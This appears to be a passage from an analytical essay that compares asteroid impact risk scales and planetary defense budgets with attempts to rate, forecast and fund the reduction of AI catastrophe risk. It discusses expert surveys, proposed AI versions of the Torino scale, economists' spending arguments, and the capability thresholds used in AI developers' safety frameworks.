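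JWST observations on 18 and 26 February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact. The asteroid was about 25 times fainter than anything ground telescopes can detect, and three groups measured its position separately to guard against mistakes. The standard deviation of its predicted position fell from 23,000 kilometers to 720. The new prediction placed it 280,610 kilometers along the strip, about 28 standard deviations from the Moon. NASA and ESA announced the result on 5 March, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4* page. The asteroid will pass about 22,900 kilometers from the Moon's center.

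The same observations could have confirmed an impact. If the asteroid had been heading for the middle of the Moon, the probability would have risen to about 93%, with almost seven years left to respond.

Wiegert and colleagues want planetary defense to cover the space between Earth and the Moon, and Faggioli and colleagues suggest assessing lunar impacts routinely. A duty to warn of lunar impacts would cost almost nothing, and satellite operators would be obvious people to warn. The case for using the same planning threshold as for Earth impacts is weaker, because most lunar impacts of this size would do little harm on Earth. Governments would have more reason to plan a deflection if people were living on the Moon.

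### New telescopes and the number of warnings

Astronomers expect more cases like 2024 YR4. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began observing in 2025 with an 8.4-meter telescope. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, no earlier than September 2027. Borzych reports that the two telescopes together should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current surveys. The Minor Planet Center expects to receive ten times as much data by 2028, according to SMPAG.

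Specialists expected more asteroids to reach Torino level 1, but their estimates ranged from several a year to one a month, compared with two or three a year now. New surveys find more asteroids but can also rule out impacts sooner. NEO Surveyor would probably have spotted 2024 YR4 a month or two before ATLAS did, and could have tracked it for a few weeks longer.

The rate at which asteroids hit Earth limits how many official warnings there can be. Fireball records suggest that asteroids at least 10 meters wide hit about once a decade, so those reaching a 1% impact probability can average at most ten a year. For asteroids at least 50 meters wide, the limit is one every 50 years. IAWN issued one warning in its first eleven years. If warnings rose toward ten a year, nearly all the additional ones would be for asteroids too small for SMPAG to plan missions against.

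Small asteroids are also harder to rule out because they fade sooner. De Wit and colleagues considered a hypothetical 10-meter asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4. Surveys could have discovered it in December 2024, but by early February it would have been too faint for ground-based telescopes while its impact probability was still above 1%. IAWN would have had to warn every UN member state, and without JWST the warning might have remained in effect for years.

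If such warnings become common, officials may start to ignore them. IAWN could notify governments only about asteroids at least 20 meters wide, the size at which its criteria call for preparations on the ground. It could report smaller ones only to observers, unless an impact is close.

Astronomers would still have to rule out impacts by small asteroids. They asked for reserved time on the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) for such emergencies and did not get it, although the telescope's managers granted time for 2024 YR4. The 2025 program to observe that asteroid took about ten hours, including time to point the telescope and change instruments. Ten such programs a year would take about 100 hours, or a little over 1% of JWST's time.

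## Attempts to rate AI catastrophe as asteroids are rated

Some researchers have compared AI catastrophe to an approaching asteroid, and at least two proposals rate AI risks on a scale modeled on the Torino Scale. An asteroid's rating starts from a calculated orbit, whereas the probabilities for AI catastrophe come from asking people for their estimates. Critics doubt that such estimates can guide policy.

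### Tegmark's and Russell's asteroids

In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark asks readers to suppose that astronomers have found a large asteroid and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He thinks people would rush to deflect it. He says half of AI researchers give AI the same chance of causing extinction, yet the main responses have been denial, mockery and resignation. His expectation that people would act on the asteroid is reasonable under the asteroid rules, because one that large with a 10% chance of hitting would rate 7 on the Torino Scale, high enough to warrant international contingency planning.

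His figure for AI researchers, which comes from a 2022 survey, is a little high. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a larger survey from 2023 of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on that survey, the median chance of extinction or something like it was 5% on three of four question wordings and 10% on the other. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) says that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance, so his "half" is true only at the top of that range.

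A bigger problem with the comparison is that real astronomers would not disagree like this for long. Even when 2024 YR4's estimated impact probability peaked, the three monitoring systems' figures were within one percentage point of one another. If half of astronomers said 10% and the rest said something much lower, they would look for the measurement or assumption behind the difference, but AI researchers have no shared calculation to check.

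In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell uses an asteroid to argue against putting off work on the risks of AI. He was answering Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had likened worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thinks that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, a worldwide emergency project would begin at once rather than in 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take.

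Russell's asteroid comparison is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a danger only because it is decades away, but his asteroid is certain to hit. In 2005, when an Apophis impact was uncertain, NASA chose to wait eight years for better data because it had calculated that enough time would remain afterward. Nobody can make such a schedule for AI, since nobody knows when decisive evidence will arrive or how long a solution will take. If the risk is substantial, as the comparison assumes, that uncertainty favors starting early.

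In testimony from December 2025 for the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, Russell said that the extinction risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers. He said people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, which quotes the testimony. In February 2026 he said that AI companies were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026).

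That factor comes from dividing probabilities of 10% to 50% by 1 in 100 million, which compares a total probability with a yearly one. A 25% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 2.8% a year, or 2.8 million times Russell's standard. If the 25% is roughly right, the gap is very large either way. Russell also testified that he could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from.

### Turchin and Denkenberger's colors

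Turchin and Denkenberger (2017) wanted one simple scale on which the public and officials could compare every threat to humanity. Their *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* takes the idea of color codes from the Torino Scale and matches each color to a level of prevention from an earlier classification. Its probabilities are for human extinction in the next 100 years.

| Color | Probability | Matching action | Example |
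|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives and deployment programs | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programs, such as a carbon tax, and public investment | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing, population control and sweeping regulation | Loss of control over AI |
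| Purple | Imminent | An economy on an extreme war footing | A crisis like that over Cuba in 1962 |

In a second table, which sorts risks by probability and severity, Turchin and Denkenberger put AI with the wrong goals at 1% to 10%. For human extinction, that probability alone would have made AI orange rather than red. They thought such an AI could destroy all life on Earth and spread beyond it, and their rules let experts raise a color for severity or urgency. But they also considered the probability too uncertain to determine the color, and suggested that experts could simply agree to call AI red.

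In an online summary, Turchin and Denkenberger say that the probability of the most serious risks is unknown but the required level of prevention is known, so the action can determine the color. This reverses the Torino Scale, in which the color guides the action. An official who asked what a red rating calls for would learn only that the experts had already decided a great deal should be done. The actions listed for red also fit AI poorly. Rationing and population control would do little to make AI safe, and a crash research program, listed under orange, seems more useful for an unsolved technical problem.

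They defend the approach by arguing that the right response rarely depends on the exact probability. For example, they think an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact would need nearly the same preventive action as one with a 25% chance. On their own scale, though, 5% is orange and 25% is red. The American benchmarks also separate the two cases, since agencies would consider a reconnaissance mission at 5% but a deflection only above 10%.

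Their scale also rates a whole class of events, such as all asteroid impacts, while the Torino Scale rates one object at a time. A Torino rating falls to 0 when observations rule out the impact. Turchin and Denkenberger would move AI to purple if it became certain that human-level AI will arrive within a century and will probably do harm, but they don't describe any evidence that would move it back to orange.

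### Dorigo's AI Torino scale

Tommaso Dorigo, a particle physicist, proposed a Torino scale for AI on the website Science 2.0 after signing an open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development. He lists seven threats, from stock market disruption to a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and judges the likelihood and severity of each over several time frames. The two judgments give an index from 0 to 10.

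| Severity | Index |
|---|---|
| Low: limited to one region, system or topic | 0 to 4 |
| Medium: major disruption of society | 4 if the likelihood is at most 0.01%, rising to 8 if it is 10% to 50% |
| High: a threat to humanity's existence | 9 if the likelihood is at most 0.01%, otherwise 10 |

An existential threat therefore can't score below 9 on Dorigo's index, even if its probability is one in a billion. On the Torino Scale, levels 9 and 10 are for certain impacts, and even a huge asteroid rates 0 if its chance of hitting is small enough. Dorigo's index would also stay at 10 if new evidence cut the likelihood of a disaster from 40% to 0.02%. For an existential threat, the index shows little more than that the threat is classed as existential.

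Dorigo calls his likelihoods totally arbitrary and writes that nobody should use the values to allocate resources. He hoped that arguing over the numbers would at least make people discuss the threats in a structured way, and a crude index may be enough for that.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and less than 0.01% from Yann LeCun, another pioneer. Some estimates are for extinction, while others include any permanent loss of human control.

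The answer also depends on who is asked. In one version of the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median between 40% and 60% on a slightly altered version of the question before the event began. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most.

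These numbers reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside heard a safety alarm, as if an aircraft maker had said it about its next plane. Binzel could fix a similar problem with "careful monitoring" at Torino level 1 by rewriting the official text, but AI researchers have no such text.

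The most useful recent figures for testing the asteroid scales on AI come from a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. This would not necessarily mean extinction, but the outcome is defined and the forecasts have dates. The experts answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

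### The panel's forecast on the Torino and Palermo scales

What follows is only an illustration, because two of the inputs have to be invented. The Torino chart needs an impact energy. One way to supply it is to ask how large an asteroid would have to be to kill a similar share of humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger define a global catastrophe as at least a billion deaths, and estimate that asteroids cause one about every million years. On the Palermo Scale's background curve, that frequency corresponds to

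E = (0.03 / 0.000001)^(1/0.8) = about 400,000 megatons

The Palermo formula needs a background rate, for which the same one-in-a-million yearly rate can serve. The end of 2100 was 74.5 years away at the time of the survey, so a 10% chance by then gives

rating = log₁₀ [0.10 / (0.000001 × 74.5)] = +3.1

| Scenario and period | Median forecast | Torino level | Palermo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, by 2030 | 0.08% | 2 | +2.2 |
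| Slow progress, by 2050 | 1% | 7 | +2.6 |
| Slow progress, by 2100 | 2% | 7 | +2.4 |
| Rapid progress, by 2030 | 1% | 7 | +3.3 |
| Rapid progress, by 2050 | 5% | 7 | +3.3 |
| Rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 7 | +3.1 |

All of these ratings are above the Palermo record of +1.1 set by Apophis, and five of the six would warrant international contingency planning. But the ratings depend on invented inputs. At 1,000 megatons, the 10% forecast would rate 4 on the Torino Scale instead of 7. An outcome in which humans survive but permanently lose control has no sensible energy equivalent.

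The choice of background rate matters even more. The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. With that as the background, the rating becomes log₁₀(0.10 / 0.15), or −0.18, which is also the highest rating that 2024 YR4 received. The closest counterpart to the asteroid background would be the past frequency of AI catastrophes, but that frequency is zero, and dividing by it leaves the rating undefined.

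The forecasts also lack an impact date. An asteroid's impact probability applies to a specific day, and the threat ends if that day passes safely. For AI, 2100 is only the end of the period forecasters were asked about. A longer period raises both the forecast probability and the background risk it is compared with, which is why the ratings for rapid progress barely change from 2030 to 2100. NASA worked backward from Apophis's possible impact date to find the last safe moment for a decision, which nobody can do without a date.

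Sebastian Benthall, in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), calculates risk by multiplying the probability of a hazard by the value exposed to it and by how vulnerable that value is. He makes the more basic objection that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. Forecasters have to imagine AI systems that do not exist yet, and may imagine different ones, while astronomers can identify the object they are rating.

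### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against using these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, reasoning from a trusted model, or pointing to a good record of personal judgment.

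They single out asteroid impact as the existential risk for which counting and modeling work. Scientists can extrapolate the background rate of large impacts from thousands of recorded small ones, and use physics to estimate how big an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The impact probability for a known asteroid is even better grounded, because it is calculated from that asteroid's measured orbit.

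Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a suitable set of past events nor a model for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe. Forecasters have looked to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The unknowns concern technical progress and government, which don't follow equations of motion as asteroids do.

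Forecasters can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe only by judgment, and their estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Experienced forecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

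The experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the forecasters' lower quartile. If estimates for an asteroid spanned that range, some would be well above the 1% at which IAWN sends a warning and others well below it.

Nor, they argue, can anyone tell from past performance which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never goes below 1%. If the questions have true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. With a floor of ε, the average difference under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, is about ε². Chance variation hides a difference that small until the number of questions reaches roughly

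N = 1/ε⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

This shows that a forecaster's general record is almost no evidence of accuracy on rare events, but Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call such overestimates undetectable. A test using only rare events would detect them much sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens. If the forecasts were correct, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so it would be evidence that they were too high. The main obstacle is that a forecaster who is accurate about other rare events may not be accurate about AI.

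Astronomers have no such record for 1% impact forecasts either, because there have been too few cases. There is still good reason to trust these forecasts, because the same orbit calculations correctly predict, night after night, where asteroids will appear. Estimates of AI catastrophe have no comparable routine test.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that estimates of AI risk hardly change with new evidence. The organizers of the 2022 tournament reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they were paid for persuading others. The impact probability of 2024 YR4, by contrast, fell from 3.1% to 0.004% in six days.

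This part of the objection is somewhat overstated for newer forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the expert panel revised its expectations about when advanced AI will arrive. The panel also estimates the risk for 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so signs of rapid progress should move its estimate toward 10%. But a fivefold change is small compared with a hundredfold disagreement, and no observation so far could settle whether 10% is right if progress is rapid.

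### Estimates that depend on the response

Another difficulty, raised by a reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that an asteroid's impact probability leaves out anything people might do about it. If it included a deflection that was sure to succeed, it would be zero, and officials might wrongly conclude that the deflection was unnecessary. AI risk has no natural figure of this kind, because people create the risk and companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product.

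An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that they will act. The forecaster reports

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If a government takes a 3.8% risk as a reason to do nothing, the risk rises to 20%. Two forecasters who agree entirely about the technology could also report very different numbers because one trusts governments more than the other does.

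Real estimates also depend on whether people take precautions. The University of Queensland (2026) reports a study in which experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. If nobody acted, they thought 18 of the 24 were more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical precautions, the number fell to five.

The Queensland figures suggest that forecasters can give separate estimates for action and inaction, so probabilities may be useful for AI risk, although the commenter concluded that they are entirely useless. Deciding whether a precaution is worthwhile requires the difference between those estimates. Making them requires agreement on what counts as inaction, which is simple for an asteroid but hard for AI.

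### Acting on uncertain estimates

Defenders of AI estimates can point out that governments often act on expert judgment. A 2022 US law requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess risks that could set back civilization or end the human species (Willis et al., 2024). Asteroid policy also relies on judgment. SMPAG chose its 1% threshold as a compromise, and NASA's directive on notification sets no numerical threshold and leaves the decision to one officer.

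These examples show that a government may take precautions without a calculated probability, but not that it can use a judged probability as a trigger. The NASA officer uses judgment in deciding how to respond to an impact probability that three systems have calculated. A rule requiring action at a 10% chance of AI catastrophe would need someone to decide whose estimate to use.

Freitas Groff (2023) tried to answer the objection about past events by collecting many possible comparisons, including the yearly chance of extinction by an asteroid and of a major AI-related disaster. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect. But the result still depends on which comparisons are included and how much weight each one gets, and he notes that using them requires several such decisions.

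Another reply is that an unreliable estimate doesn't show that the risk is small. If an official can't decide between 12% and 0.12% and gives them equal weight, the average is about 6%. To get the average below 1%, the official would have to give the higher estimate a weight of less than about 7%, which would require a positive reason to distrust it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to discount high estimates. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high estimate can signal commitment within the AI safety community. They also doubt that combining many forecasts helps, since most forecasters might share the same biases. These reasons are fair, but nobody can check the estimates, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't say how much to discount them.

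Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusion goes further than their argument. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgment about the size and causes of that risk. They plan to defend this claim in a later essay. Several readers objected that uncertainty doesn't favor either side. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it isn't evidence that the danger is low.

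They recommend policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also work if the risk is high, and this seems right. The asteroid rules similarly call for cheap planning at a lower probability than costly missions. Likewise, weak evidence can justify cheap preparations for AI, while a ban or a long pause needs a stronger case.

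Research is one such preparation. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. This reasoning applies whether the risk is 1% or 20%, but it assumes that mathematicians could reduce the risk by that much, which nobody has measured either.

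Narayanan accepts forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because people can check them within a few years. He co-wrote the paper that introduced the expert panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), with Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues. A good record on milestones would be the closest AI equivalent to correctly predicting where an asteroid will appear next week. Astronomers can use the same equations to predict an impact, but a forecaster who correctly predicts what AI will be able to do in 2030 still has to judge whether people will keep control of it.

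## What spending on asteroid defense implies for spending on AI risk

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe may still disagree about how much to spend on preventing one. In 2025 Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, argued that the United States should spend a substantial share of its GDP on reducing the risk. Judith Chevalier, another economist, replied that governments have spent far less on protecting people from asteroids than his method implies they should.

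### Jones's argument from the value of a life

When US agencies write safety rules, they typically value a statistical life at about $10 million, so sparing each of 1,000 people a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is worth $10,000 per person. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) adds that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. His argument places no value on future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

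Jones then built a model that accounts for how much the spending would reduce the risk. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He values a life at $7.5 million, because an American who now has 40 years left to live would have only 30 left by then.

In the model, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the right amount at at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year.

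The model's main result, 15.8% of GDP, looks too high by Jones's own standard. Removing all of the removable risk would be worth 0.5% × $7.5 million, or $37,500 per person. Spread over ten years, that is $3,750 a year, or 4.4% of GDP, so spending 15.8% can't be worthwhile. At that rate, each person would pay about $134,000 over the decade to cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth about $25,000. The model seems to count ten years of spending as one year's.

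With that corrected, even the first dollar spent in the main case would bring only about 30 cents of benefit. If the risk were 5%, the first dollar would bring about $1.50, and some spending would be justified again. The correction doesn't affect Jones's simpler point that it would be worth spending up to $75,000 per person to remove a 1% risk of extinction entirely. The case for actual spending depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove.

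### Chevalier's calculation

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk. But she doubts that rules for car and airplane safety show what people will pay to prevent extinction, and she thinks asteroid defense is a closer comparison. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and a country that pays to deflect one protects the whole world.

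She starts with two yearly probabilities: 1 in 700,000 for an impact that could end civilization, and 1 in 20,000 for one that could destroy a city. The United States covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the city-destroying impacts:

1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 = 2.4 in a million per year

She guesses that American spending has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, the period Jones uses, that removes a 12-in-a-million chance of losing the US population of 340 million:

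0.000012 × 340 million = 4,080 expected lives

She puts the cost at $3 billion, or $735,000 per life. She rounds this to $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

Her cost estimate is generous, as she says. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) gives yearly figures, some of them projections. If NASA's later figure for 2024 replaces Dreier's, they total about $1.2 billion for 2015 to 2024. At that cost, her method gives about $300,000 per life.

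### Testing the $0.75 million figure

The weakest step in Chevalier's calculation is counting a city-destroying impact as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Without that impact, the spending saves about 2,430 expected lives, at $1.2 million each. Including it with a realistic death toll makes almost no difference, because even if it killed a million Americans, halving the risk for ten years would save only five more expected lives.

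An impact that could end civilization might not kill everyone either. *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold* (Boslough, 2019) describes Chapman and Morrison's 1994 assessment, which assumed that an impact just large enough to cause a global catastrophe would kill a quarter of humanity. If a quarter of Americans died, the cost would rise to $4.9 million per life, not far below Jones's benchmark.

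A larger problem is that much of the risk had gone before most of the money was spent. The 1-in-700,000 figure is roughly the background rate for asteroids a kilometer wide. Surveys have found more than 90% of those, and none is on course to hit Earth in the near future. Boslough reports that the surveys cut expected impact deaths worldwide from about 3,000 a year to about 100. If only a tenth of the original risk of a civilization-ending impact remained when Chevalier's ten years began, halving that remainder would save about 240 American lives, at $12 million each.

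The ten-year period has the opposite effect on the result. It fits Jones's model, in which AI either causes extinction after ten years or doesn't, but an asteroid survey can rule out impacts for a century.

| Assumptions | Expected American lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
| No city-destroying impacts | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
| The same, but a global catastrophe kills a quarter of Americans | 610 | $4.9 million |
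| No city-destroying impacts, everyone dies, and earlier surveys had removed 90% of the risk | 240 | $12 million |
| The same as the previous row, but the benefit lasts 100 years | 2,430 | $1.2 million |

The tenfold gap between asteroid spending and Jones's benchmark depends on the assumptions used. Under most of them, the United States has spent less than the benchmark, but under one it has spent more.

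Chevalier also assumes constant returns, meaning that each extra dollar buys as much safety as the last. She acknowledges that diminishing returns would imply a higher value of a life, and the early surveys suggest that returns diminish steeply. NASA spent less than $4 million a year on finding asteroids in the five years after 2005. Even at $10 million a year for a decade, the surveys would have prevented 29,000 expected deaths worldwide over the next ten years at about $3,400 each.

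That low price shows that the surveys were a bargain, not that governments value a life at only $3,400. Someone who buys a $20 smoke alarm might have been willing to pay far more. To learn how much a government is willing to pay, one needs the price of the next measure it turned down, and Chevalier's average doesn't give that price.

### What politics delivered

Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, describes Chevalier's figure as a "revealed social preference". The history of NASA's budget makes that hard to accept. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but provided no money to do it. In the following years, NASA spent less on asteroid searches than it budgeted for its headquarters staff's travel.

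Spending then grew from $3.7 million in 2009 to $157 million in 2019, although Dreier points out that the arguments for it had hardly changed. Two large increases came when NASA wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and, later, to tow one to the Moon's orbit for them. The Chelyabinsk explosion probably had nothing to do with the second increase, because the White House had already settled its budget request by then. Congress began paying for the deflection test DART before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory managing DART had no other planetary mission coming up.

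Planetary defense budgets are probably a poor measure of how much the public values a life. They rose about fortyfold in ten years, and it is much more likely that the field gained more influential supporters than that the public came to value a life forty times as much.

Governments also pay very different amounts to save lives in other areas. Boslough cites sea rescues in the Mediterranean in 2014, which saved 100,000 migrants for about $120 million, or $1,200 each. The European Union then reduced the funding. Values of several million dollars per life apply mainly in rich countries, to risks that the law covers and that people haven't chosen. A low figure for asteroids may therefore reflect who is at risk and who can demand protection.

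None of this refutes Chevalier's main point. She grants that Jones may be right about what governments should spend. Past government spending is the relevant evidence for predicting what they will spend on AI risk, but it is weak evidence of how much people value their lives.

### Asteroid budgets in 2026

NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defense in 2024 and a request of $304.2 million for 2026, of which $266.3 million was for one telescope, NEO Surveyor. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. If NASA's other planetary defense work received the $38 million requested, the 2026 total is about $338 million, or roughly $1 per American. This total is an estimate because NASA had published no spending plan for 2026 by 20 April, according to the House Science Committee's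 *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

The 2027 budget is unsettled. In April the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46% but keeping the NEO Surveyor telescope (Dreier 2026, *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*). A House committee bill in May included $283.7 million for the telescope (AGU 2026). The White House later asked Congress to prepare for a stopgap law that would run until 31 March 2027 (The Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science Action Hub*).

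Along with the telescope, the White House kept two other science missions that were close to launch, so the telescope's stage of construction may explain its survival just as well as special protection for planetary defense would. In the 2025 plan, planetary defense funding falls from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, after the telescope's planned launch.

Even the 2026 budget is small compared with the $1 billion a year that the astronomer Martin Rees concluded was worth spending to reduce the risk of a catastrophic impact. He multiplied the probability of such an impact by its cost. His figure is for the whole world, though, and it is a rough estimate that assumes a billion deaths every few million years.

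### Why AI risk may attract even less

Chevalier suggests that people may want protection from extinction but put little pressure on governments to pay for it because they can't judge small probabilities. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, because the probability is subjective. She observes that in 2025, Congress and the president maintained planetary defense spending in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

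She also considers that people might care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Boslough thinks one could argue the opposite, that humanity is worth more than the sum of its members. We can't settle this from asteroid budgets, since they have depended so much on other things.

Chevalier's other explanation is free riding. Only the United States and Europe spend much on asteroid defense, and everyone else benefits without paying. ESA's Hera mission, which follows up DART, cost about $398 million over several years. Chevalier puts European spending per person at about half the American level, which matches the lower value that European studies place on a life. The $3 billion of American spending comes to only about $52,000 per life saved if the calculation counts all eight billion people and leaves out city-destroying impacts.

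But free riding explains the low world total better than it explains her $0.75 million, which counts only American lives. The United States could hardly have been relying on other countries for asteroid defense, since almost nobody else was doing it.

Free riding could be more harmful for AI than for asteroid defense. A country that pays nothing for asteroid defense doesn't increase the danger, but a country that races to build AI can profit from increasing it. Suppose there are two countries, and racing earns a country $100 billion but adds a risk of catastrophe with an expected cost of $60 billion to each. The table shows the result for the country deciding whether to race.

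| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $0 | −$60 billion |
| Race | +$40 billion | −$20 billion |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. Chevalier worries that American restraint would encourage other countries to race, particularly poorer ones with more to gain from quick growth. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face the same dilemma. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

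Safety research is less vulnerable to free riding than restraint is, because a country that pays for research still gains even if others use the results for free. If the research removed a 1% risk of extinction, it would be worth $7,500 to each American at Chevalier's $0.75 million per life, or about $255 billion a year for ten years across the United States. Removing a 0.1% risk would be worth about $25 billion a year over the same period.

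The support for asteroid defense is also somewhat encouraging. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults said it should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it, although respondents gave up nothing by naming a priority. Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* describes long-standing support from both parties. European and American scientists work together on Hera, whereas Chevalier calls similar efforts on AI new and controversial.

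Having a known remedy helped the cooperation on asteroids. Engineers can say what a telescope or a deflection mission would cost and roughly what it would achieve. Also, no industry loses money if an asteroid misses. Nobody can yet say how much spending $255 billion a year would reduce AI risk. In Jones's simulations, when spending did little good, the best amount to spend was often zero, however highly he valued a life. Early spending on AI risk could therefore be most useful for finding out which measures work.

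## The thresholds AI developers and governments use instead

Since nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe, AI developers mostly promise safeguards based on what their systems can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. A common example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Developers publish these thresholds in documents called safety frameworks.

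### Why developers measure ability

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a test in which novices work through the main steps of a simulated biological attack, some with an AI model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps.

Getting from there to a probability of catastrophe requires knowing how many people would try. Suppose 100 people a year would attempt an attack, and a government accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that a model makes one succeed. The model may then raise each attacker's chance of success by at most

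0.001 / 100 = 0.00001, or 0.001%

With ten attackers, the limit would be ten times higher. Nobody knows how many attackers there are, and a trial with a few hundred novices couldn't detect such a small change anyway.

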